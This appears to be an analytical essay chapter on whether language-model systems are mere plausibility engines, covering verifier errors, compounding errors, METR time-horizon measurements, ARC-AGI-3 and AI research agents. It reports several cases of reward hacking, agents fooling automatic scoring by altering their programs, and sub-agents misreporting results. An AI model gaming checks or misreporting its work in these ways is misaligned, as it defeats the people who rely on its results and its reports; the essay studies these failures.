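The formula fails when the errors follow a pattern. If a verifier always accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, a model can earn the full reward by giving only answers of that kind. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that when a task asks for a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples, models trained this way often just list each example's label. The list can pass a check on those examples, but it can't be used to label a new one.

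*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, includes one in which a yes-or-no judge graded answers to mathematics problems. Training collapsed in five of ten runs, and 88% of the wrong answers that the judge accepted were empty. The model had found a flaw in the judge that had nothing to do with mathematics.

It is unclear how often training creates this behaviour and how often it only brings out what was already there. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reviews evidence for both accounts. Six models first learned from worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six then began to hack within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Without those examples, two of eight models also learned to hack, and their real performance stalled.

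A verifier that is right about every answer can still leave the reasons for those answers unchecked. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models had to explain decisions made under a written policy. A check on the outcome alone picked the unfaithful explanation over the faithful one 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. Training on outcomes can therefore produce correct decisions without encouraging models to give honest reasons for them.

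### How far "trained for plausibility" still applies

The phrase "trained for plausibility" is accurate for pretraining, where plausible text means likely text. RLHF trains a model to produce text that convinces a rater, which people also call plausible. The two can differ. In the simulated shop, a confident account of a product's features earned more approval than an admission of ignorance, though it may be no more common in human writing. Critics who call language models plausibility engines often switch between these meanings. On questions that raters can't check, their case is stronger against training for approval than against next-token prediction, because training for approval can teach a model to disregard information it has.

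The phrase is wrong for problems with a reliable verifier. If different answers had been correct, a model trained on these problems would have given different answers, regardless of what most people believe. This is sensitivity in Nozick's sense, provided that the training counts as part of the method, so it is another counterexample to premise 3 as worded.

The argument needs only a weaker premise, and that premise still holds. All three kinds of training shape a current system's weights, but training on checked answers may have had almost no effect on what the system says about a medieval trade route or a friend's motives. Unless habits learned on checked problems carry over to such questions, its answers will still depend on what people wrote and what raters liked.

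## Finding and correcting errors over long tasks

Premise 3 of the plausibility argument covers use as well as training. A system with gaps in its training could still give answers that depend on the facts if it noticed and corrected its mistakes while working. This matters most in long tasks, where one uncorrected mistake can ruin hours of good work.

### The compounding-error argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of language models, argues that errors accumulate as a model writes. Language models are autoregressive, which means that each token they produce becomes part of the input for the next. Let *e* be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

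P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*.

LeCun presented this formula on slides and concluded that language models "cannot be made factual", as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. In posts reproduced on a Japanese web page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he added that training can make *e* smaller but can't eliminate the problem.

If we apply the formula to the steps of a task instead of tokens, we get the multiplicative barrier again. The table shows the chance of success when each step has a 1% chance of error.

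| Steps | No errors caught | 90% of errors caught and fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 0.005% |

Fixing 90% of errors reduces the effective error rate from 1% to 0.1%, so the system can complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. The bottom row supports LeCun's point that a lower error rate only delays the collapse in the chance of success. But the formula also applies to a person who leaves one step in a thousand wrong, so it doesn't identify a weakness unique to language models.

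### Independent and irreversible errors

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and impossible to undo. Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that whether this holds in real systems is an open question, especially for systems guided by a verifier. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts that Fridman asked whether training data might instead pull a model back towards the truth.

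Whether errors are independent greatly affects how often long tasks succeed. Suppose the average error rate is 1% per step because one task in ten has a 10% error rate per step and the other nine have none. Then 90% of 1,000-step tasks succeed, whereas almost none would if every step had an independent 1% chance of error.

In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov and Dong (2025) argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the rest become easier to predict as a text gets longer. If 50 of 1,000 tokens each have a 1% chance of error and the others have none, the whole text is correct about 60% of the time. That chance still falls exponentially if the number of risky tokens grows with the text, and levels off only if the number stops growing, which Arbuzov and Dong expect on some tasks.

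Dependence between errors can also make things worse. For example, a model annotating a chess game may write that a queen has gone when it is still on the board, and then suggest moves that make no sense. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured this kind of accumulation in text from models of the GPT-2 era. More recently, *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models repetitive tasks with one right answer at every step. Accuracy was nearly perfect on short sequences, then fell to zero around a certain length, faster than a constant error rate would predict. LeCun's formula was too optimistic there. (A system that could run code could do many tasks of this kind with a short program.)

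The assumption that errors are irreversible is harder to defend. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that adding to a long output never brings it closer to a correct one. For code, it suggests measuring the distance from a correct output by the number of failed tests. But an agent (a system that uses tools to work through a task in many steps) can edit its program until a failed test passes, which reduces that distance. The assumption therefore doesn't hold for an agent that debugs its own code.

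### Revising without outside feedback

A system that revises its work can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Suppose a model asked to check its answers corrects 30% of the wrong ones but spoils 5% of the right ones. If half its first answers are right, revision raises its accuracy from 50% to 62.5%. If 90% are right, revision lowers its accuracy to 88.5%, because it has many more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct. In a long task with a 1% error rate, a check that fixes 90% of errors still adds more errors than it removes if it spoils more than about 0.9% of the correct steps.

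In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues reported in "Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that revision sometimes made their answers worse. Those models are now old. "When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?" (2026) describes later methods that directly train models to correct themselves. SCoRe uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to improve its answer over several turns, and S²R trains a model to check and correct its own work.

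*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that small models, both reasoning and ordinary, became less accurate as they kept correcting themselves. This is weak evidence about the largest systems. Reasoning models also do much of their revising before they give a first answer, so a test of further revision measures only what the extra round adds.

Even a well-trained model can't find every mistake by rereading its work. If it wrongly treats a software function as taking two arguments instead of three, it may make the same mistake when it checks the code. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of errors would together catch 99%. Adding the second check would raise the chance of completing 1,000 steps from 37% to 90%, but the chance would stay at 37% if the second check missed the same errors as the first.

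### Checking with tools

Tools can supply information that the model lacks. For the function with three arguments, running the code produces an error message whether or not the model predicted one. A search engine can provide evidence about a factual claim, and a proof checker can reject an invalid step in a formal proof. In 2023 Zhibin Gou and colleagues reported that language models could correct themselves with CRITIC, a method in which a model uses outside tools to criticise its drafts.

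Frequent checks can greatly reduce the work needed to complete a long task. Suppose a 1,000-step task has a test after every 100 steps, and the system repeats any stretch that fails. If each stretch succeeds 37% of the time, it takes 2.7 attempts on average, and the whole task takes about 2,700 steps. With a single test at the end, the system would need about 23,000 attempts at the whole task. With the frequent tests, the finished work is correct 84% of the time if they pass 1% of faulty stretches, but only 20% of the time if they pass 10%. This calculation assumes that a new attempt doesn't repeat the old mistake.

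*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) makes a related theoretical argument. In its idealised model, a single long run of reasoning becomes exponentially less reliable as it continues, but splitting the run into segments with resets stops uncertainty from building up.

A system also has to use the feedback it gets. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that models struggle to fully incorporate outside feedback. In Reynolds's account of corrective control, this would be a failure of uptake.

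Feedback is harder to use when it is noisy. Timing a model's training is useful, for example, but a system trying to speed it up has to allow for the possibility that one fast run may be luck. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, each with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. They started from a version that volunteers had already improved many times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make gains, but careful verification showed that these were random noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 produced real speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%.

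### How long a task systems can complete

METR, the research organisation in Berkeley that ran this experiment, also produces the best-known measurements of performance on long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take.
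2. It connects a model to tools and runs the resulting agent six times on each task.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a person.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent usually finishes them several times faster. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because METR wants work that nobody can easily split up. Its typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems. An agent can hardly complete such a task without correcting errors.

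The table gives the estimates that METR (2026) published in January for four models, followed by two later ones.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
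| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (2026) | At least 16 hours | Beyond reliable measurement |

If the compounding formula held with a fixed number of steps per minute of human work, GPT-5's error rate after corrections would be about one sixtieth of GPT-4's. The measurements show that whatever limit LeCun's argument implies has risen a lot in a few years, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from making fewer errors and how much from fixing more of them.

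They also suggest that most failures come from something specific about the task, which the agent gets wrong every time, rather than from accumulated bad luck. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result six times in a row. Trying again wouldn't help with the consistent failures, but a new tool or better training might.

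Figures from inside OpenAI also fit the formula poorly. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the company's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. With a constant error rate, doubling the length of a task should reduce a 46% success rate to about 21%, not 35%. However, researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so the longer tasks may be easier in other ways.

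### How far to trust the measurements

The estimates for the best models rest on few tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those and used estimates for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, although she works at METR and thinks its software tasks are among the best available. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

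Reanalyses suggest that the trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long tasks take humans changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, which makes the early part of the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 look more impressive than it was.

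Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Some agents pass METR's automatic scoring without doing the work, so METR uses software to flag suspicious runs and has several people review them. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. An agent that alters its program until it fools the test is correcting its work effectively, but towards the wrong goal.

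Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, since the main problem with generative AI has been reliability. With a constant error rate, a 16-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to about five hours at 80% and only 14 minutes at 99%. METR's chart shows about four hours at 80% for Mythos Preview, but METR hasn't measured the 99% horizon because this would require many more short tasks. Marcus is right that a company couldn't leave such a system unsupervised on day-long jobs where failure is expensive. But people fail at these tasks too. METR bases most of its human times on successful attempts alone, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

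Real work is also harder to check than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The estimates he compares these with, based on METR's trend, are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times professionals who are new to each task. Naam reports that someone familiar with the work might be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four, even after he adjusts the OpenAI figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

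METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. We would expect this gap if long tasks depend on good checks.

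### Whether the correction belongs to the model or the system

Marcus thinks much of the recent progress comes from code interpreters, verification and harnesses (the software that runs a model and its tools) rather than larger models. He counts this as a success for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and programs.

Tools can't be the whole explanation, because METR gives them to weak models as well, and models with similar tools perform very differently. On the same tasks and testing software, GPT-4o had a horizon of six minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 270 minutes. When METR moved five models from one testing system to another, their horizons changed by 35% or less. Both systems provided tools, so this comparison doesn't show how the models would do without any.

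A model is much more limited without written reasoning or tools. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without letting it write out its reasoning, so it had no draft to revise. Its estimated 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The results aren't directly comparable with METR's because the tasks differ, but they suggest that written reasoning and tools let current systems complete much longer tasks.

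The plausibility argument's conclusion is about systems built on language models, so it doesn't depend on whether the model or the system deserves the credit. Marcus's objection does count against the separate claim that making language models larger will be enough.

The distinction also helps predict where correction will fail. In software, an agent can often create the check it needs by writing and running its own tests. Where it can't, people have to supply the check.

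## Whether ability carries over to unfamiliar problems and to work without answer keys

An agent that tests its own code is usually doing the kind of work its developer trained it to do. To match people in every domain, a system would also have to handle problems that nobody prepared it for, including many without an automatic check. Chollet and other sceptics expect skill that comes from training data to fail on such problems.

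### New instances, new kinds of task and new domains

Problems can be unfamiliar to different degrees. For a model trained on a million sudokus, a sudoku it has never seen is a new instance, and a logic puzzle with its own rules is a new kind of task. Deciding whether a newspaper should drop its puzzle page belongs to a new domain, which requires other facts and skills and has no answer key.

Even success on new instances is hard to establish, because test questions end up in training data. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of an American school mathematics exam. People had scored higher on the 2025 edition, but the models scored lower, possibly because they had trained on the 2024 questions.

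### What a solver does in ARC-AGI

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are the best-known attempt to measure performance on new kinds of task. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes all three versions.

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) shows the solver a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule, such as colouring in every closed outline, turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each task has its own rule and requires only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that some shapes have an inside. A task takes a person about 30 seconds.

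ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps the grids but combines several rules in one task or uses symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. These tasks take people about five minutes.

ARC-AGI-3 (2026) replaces the grids with small video games. The solver sees a board of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, so the solver has to try things, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine what the solver learned in earlier ones.

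The designers wanted every game to be a new kind of task, so they checked whether games were too similar. Two games probably had too much in common if a single program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

The score measures how quickly the solver learns. If a typical successful human player completes a level in *h* actions and the system needs *a*, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. A system that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, completing only the first level as efficiently as a person scores 1/15, or 6.7%.

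ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. The average person would therefore score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester's score at 48% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones.

### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

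The first version remained difficult for about five years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and larger language models barely helped. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that entrants then raised the best score from 33% to 55.5% in one year. Much of that gain came from test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights using the examples given in each task. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did so well in late 2024 that the organisers wanted a harder test.

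Progress on the third version was much faster. The table shows scores on games that the developers could not see.

| Model | Date | Set-up | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Common | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Common | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Common | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

Opus 4.6 had the best score at the release, 0.50%. A system would get the same score by completing only the first level, at human efficiency, in about one game in 13.

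The set-ups differ in how much of its earlier work the model can see. In July, OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores and found that the common set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the set-up also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI's products keep the reasoning and summarise a conversation when it grows too long. With those two settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

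Memory also had a large effect on Astra. With OpenAI's context management, it scored 96.7% even with the reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points more than the same model scored at maximum effort under the common set-up. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many people did, including TNW in its own coverage. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

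Astra's two scores are suited to different questions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the common set-up allows a consistent comparison between different companies' models, and a future AGI should be able to solve the games under it. For a comparison with people, the set-up that lets the model keep its thoughts seems fairer, because human testers remember their plans from one move to the next. ARC Prize plans to report both kinds of score from now on.

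Other kinds of help can give a model strategies for particular games. Before the release, researchers at Duke University built software around Opus 4.6 after studying three of the public games. The software raised the model's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but the score stayed at 0.0% on yet another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such software contains its designers' strategies, which don't transfer to games that need different ones. By contrast, keeping a model's reasoning and summarising its history supply no strategy for any game, and Astra's 99.9% is an average over dozens of hidden games.

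### Practice on similar puzzles

ARC's designers believe that developers trained models on huge numbers of ARC-like tasks for the first two versions, whether or not they were aiming at the test. In this kind of training, a model invents new tasks, tries to solve them, checks its solutions automatically and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a hidden task is just a new instance of a kind of task the model has already practiced.

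*ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number code for colours in its reasoning, calling 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model had clearly seen ARC data. We can't tell from this how much of its score came from practice, since a person who has done many such puzzles may also be good at reasoning.

For the third version, the designers made the hidden games unlike the public ones. A developer could still train a model on thousands of games of its own with the same controls and kind of board. The scores can't show whether OpenAI trained Astra this way.

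Astra's efficiency gives some further evidence. With OpenAI's context management, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected even a system that could finish the games to need much more exploration than a person. Practice on similar games could explain some of this efficiency, since experienced players know what to try first, and the human testers had never seen such games.

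Astra also kept notes in its own compact notation on where objects were, how they affected each other and which moves to make next. In a separate trial that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. Nobody had told it the rules of one maze game with guards, but it wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the board, which is corrective control in Reynolds's sense.

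In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation describes the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. The median human attempt also took only 7.4 minutes, so the test can't show whether a system would learn a job over several months. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it covered the 55 hidden games in that set, while the testers received about $13 per game before bonuses.

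Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Chollet's expectation. Either a system built on a language model learned dozens of unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do, or practice on other games prepared it for these. The second would also be generalisation, though of a narrower kind.

### Puzzles that grow until the model fails

Shojaee and colleagues, a team at Apple, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in June 2025. They used four puzzles whose size they could vary:

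- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to change places.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own is there too.
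- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues tested the reasoning models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and was close to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their length limit. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The researchers suggested that current methods may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

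*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied that the experiment did not distinguish reasoning from typing out the answer. Its main objections were that the models had limited room to write out their answers, that some of the puzzles were impossible, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard it is to find.

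The objection about impossible puzzles is correct. For four or more pairs of actors and agents, Shojaee and colleagues used a boat that holds three people, which makes the puzzle impossible with six or more pairs. Not solving those puzzles shouldn't count as a failure by the model.

The output limit explains less of the failure. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens. If each move takes ten tokens, that is enough for 6,400 moves, which would cover 12 discs (4,095 moves) though not 13 (8,191). But the models began to fail at eight discs, which take only 255 moves.

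Compounding errors explain the failures at eight discs better. With a 1% chance of a slip on each move and no corrections, a model would finish five discs (31 moves) 73% of the time, eight discs 8% of the time and ten discs almost never. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate looks like a sudden collapse. This would also explain why the algorithm didn't help, since having the algorithm doesn't prevent slips in carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues could fairly answer that a good reasoner should execute a simple algorithm reliably. A person would use pencil and paper or write a short program, and a system that can run code could do the same.

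Two of their findings hold up despite these objections. With 12 discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50, although it got past move 100 with ten discs. It also failed River Crossing with three pairs, typically going wrong after about four moves. That puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves, and the answer would fit in a few lines. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of River Crossing beyond the smallest case. If so, these models depended on familiar examples more than a general reasoner should. However, the models date from early 2025, and Astra has since planned its way through games that have no worked examples.

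### A test based on compression

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, treat understanding something as finding a short description that reproduces it. The sequence 0101010101 has the short description "repeat 01 five times", while a sequence of coin tosses usually has no description shorter than itself. The researchers gave models 100 short binary sequences and asked for a formula that generates each one.

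They give a correct formula a hundredth of full credit if it merely copies the sequence, a tenth if it lists the positions of the 1s, and full credit otherwise. The score is that credit multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 for how well the formula compresses the sequence.

The highest-scoring language model, ChatGPT-4.5, scored 0.042 out of 1. It listed positions every time, with a compression factor of 0.419, which gives 0.1 × 0.419 = 0.042. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 and Grok 4.1 all scored 0.000. The test included no models from 2026. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues take the results as evidence that newer models are getting worse at abstraction even as they improve on ordinary benchmarks, and that further progress requires symbolic methods.

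These zeros are weak evidence about how well the models find patterns. Each means that none of a model's 100 formulas was correct, even though a formula that just copied the sequence would have been correct and scored about 0.008. Models that write working software can surely copy a short string of zeros and ones. They may have tried cleverer formulas and got them wrong, or the prompt or the marking may not have suited them.

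Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues assign the perfect score of 1.000 by design to a method their own research group developed. They also use this method to measure how well the models' formulas compress. They report no human scores on the test and don't necessarily expect people to do well, so the test can't show that models fall short of human level.

The models did much better when the test included sequences of ordinary whole numbers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attributed this to memory, since the training data contain many famous sequences with their formulas, and based their main results on binary sequences alone. This precaution is reasonable for a famous sequence like the Fibonacci numbers. But a model that finds the rule behind an obscure sequence is showing the ability the test is meant to measure, so they would need to show which successes came from memory.

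### Whether practice in one subject helps in another

The ARC tests and Apple's tests both use only puzzles. Developers have concentrated reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and it matters a great deal whether that training also improves performance in law, planning or history.

*ARC-AGI-3* gives reasons to doubt that ability carries over this way. It argues that reasoning models can automate a domain only if the underlying model already knows a lot about it and the domain provides exact feedback on what is correct, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to domain knowledge in this way. This overstates the difference, because even a brilliant barrister can't diagnose an illness without learning some medicine. Astra's success six months later fits the feedback condition, since the games show clearly when a level is complete. It fits the knowledge condition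 only if Astra had practised on similar games.

Comparing released models doesn't settle whether ability in one area carries over to another. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved an old open problem in graph theory, yet it scored 7.8% on simple games. This looked like a failure of transfer until OpenAI changed the memory settings. When a new model is better at both mathematics and law, the developer has usually changed the pretraining data, the model's size and much else, so the improvement doesn't show that skill in one field carried over to the other.

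A controlled study would train copies of one model on different material, then test them on a subject none had practised. The calibration experiment by Damani and colleagues comes close. Standard training made their small model more accurate, but almost none of that gain carried over to the six sets of questions it hadn't practised.

The results on the Apple puzzles are more encouraging. DeepSeek-R1 is DeepSeek-V3 with additional reinforcement learning, so the two have the same pretraining. When Shojaee and colleagues gave both models the same amount of computation, V3 did as well or better on small puzzles, R1 did clearly better on medium ones, and both failed on large ones. Learning to reason at length evidently helped with puzzles that the training probably didn't target. But these puzzles had exact answers, so the comparison provides little evidence about law or history.

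Games give mixed evidence of how well models cope with less tidy tasks. OpenAI reports that Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. It also beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2 by operating a computer much as a person would. That game came out after Sol's training data ends, though the first Slay the Spire came out before then and players have written about it at length. OpenAI chose to publicise these successes. Researchers at Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a notebook to record what they learned about a complex board game, and none of them had improved after 30 attempts.

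### Two research projects

Research is a good test of work without an answer key, because nobody knows the result in advance and much of the skill lies in deciding what would count as a result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report the Epoch experiment and a more ambitious one of their own. For the latter, they took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One concerned the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was how to detect that the data a model receives in use no longer resemble its training data.

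An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors and the open web to write a paper on each question. It couldn't look up the answers, because they weren't public. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised poorly motivated experiments, a lack of original contribution and writing that was almost impossible to follow. In the second project, the agent tested a few possible warning signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

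The agents did better at the engineering. They surveyed the literature, rented and repaired machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected technical errors that the agents couldn't fix. The agents fixed every error except one, a bug in the software that ran them. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a similar agent built and released an iPhone app on its own.

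The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgment. Both reviewers found the agents' first ideas sensible and close to their own. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them as soon as a test failed. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never seriously returned to the question, although it had more than 100 hours left. Neither agent spent half of its budget for model use.

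The agents got plenty of criticism by sending drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. In Reynolds's terms, the systems could detect the problem but failed at uptake. It is less clear how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

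The agents didn't fail the way a plausibility engine probably would, by writing a fluent paper with an exciting but false result. Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs and found no sign that the agents had misrepresented experiments to support a better story. The agents started with attractive claims and abandoned them when the tests came out badly. Assistants working under the main agent misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. Apart from the unjustified leap in the second paper, the facts influenced the agents' conclusions, though those conclusions weren't worth publishing.

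The experiment was small, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a superintelligence. The team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found better data but made most of the same mistakes, and this time spent its whole budget in just over two days. The team has not tested GPT-6 Astra. No human researchers attempted the same questions in six days, and the original authors took months, so the experiment shows that the agents fell short of a good conference paper but not how they compare with a person who has the same deadline.

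AI systems have had papers accepted elsewhere. One of three manuscripts by Sakana's AI Scientist passed review at a 2025 workshop, and a system called Zochi got a paper into a major conference with some human help. Kirgis and colleagues give these acceptances little weight, because a company can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Conference reviewing is also very noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again. That noise could get a mediocre paper accepted, but it is unlikely to explain two confident rejections from people who had spent months on the same questions.

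### What the weak areas lack

Models might be weak in some areas because no verifier exists, because the training data has few relevant examples, or because developers haven't given them practice. The table compares five kinds of work.

| Work | Exact check | Relevant examples in training data | Recent performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software and running experiments | Usually | Very many | Strong |
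| ARC-AGI-3 games | Yes | Few, by design | Strong since GPT-6 Astra |
| Trick questions | Yes | Many | Behind technical subjects |
| Improving at a complex board game | Yes | Probably few | No progress in 30 attempts |
| Open-ended research | No | Many finished papers, few abandoned projects | Weak |

A missing verifier can't explain every weakness. Kirgis and colleagues point out that models still haven't mastered SimpleBench, a set of multiple-choice trick questions with definite answers, but get nearly everything right on much more technical tests. They think models tend to accept a question's premise when they should challenge it. Nearly every problem in a textbook or training set makes sense as stated, so models get little practice at noticing one that doesn't.

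A lack of data doesn't explain the pattern either. Astra mastered games designed to resemble nothing on the web. Thousands of machine-learning papers are available to any model, yet the agents misjudged what makes a paper worth publishing. The papers may be the wrong kind of data, because they present the approach that worked and seldom mention the approaches the researchers gave up on or how they decided to stop.

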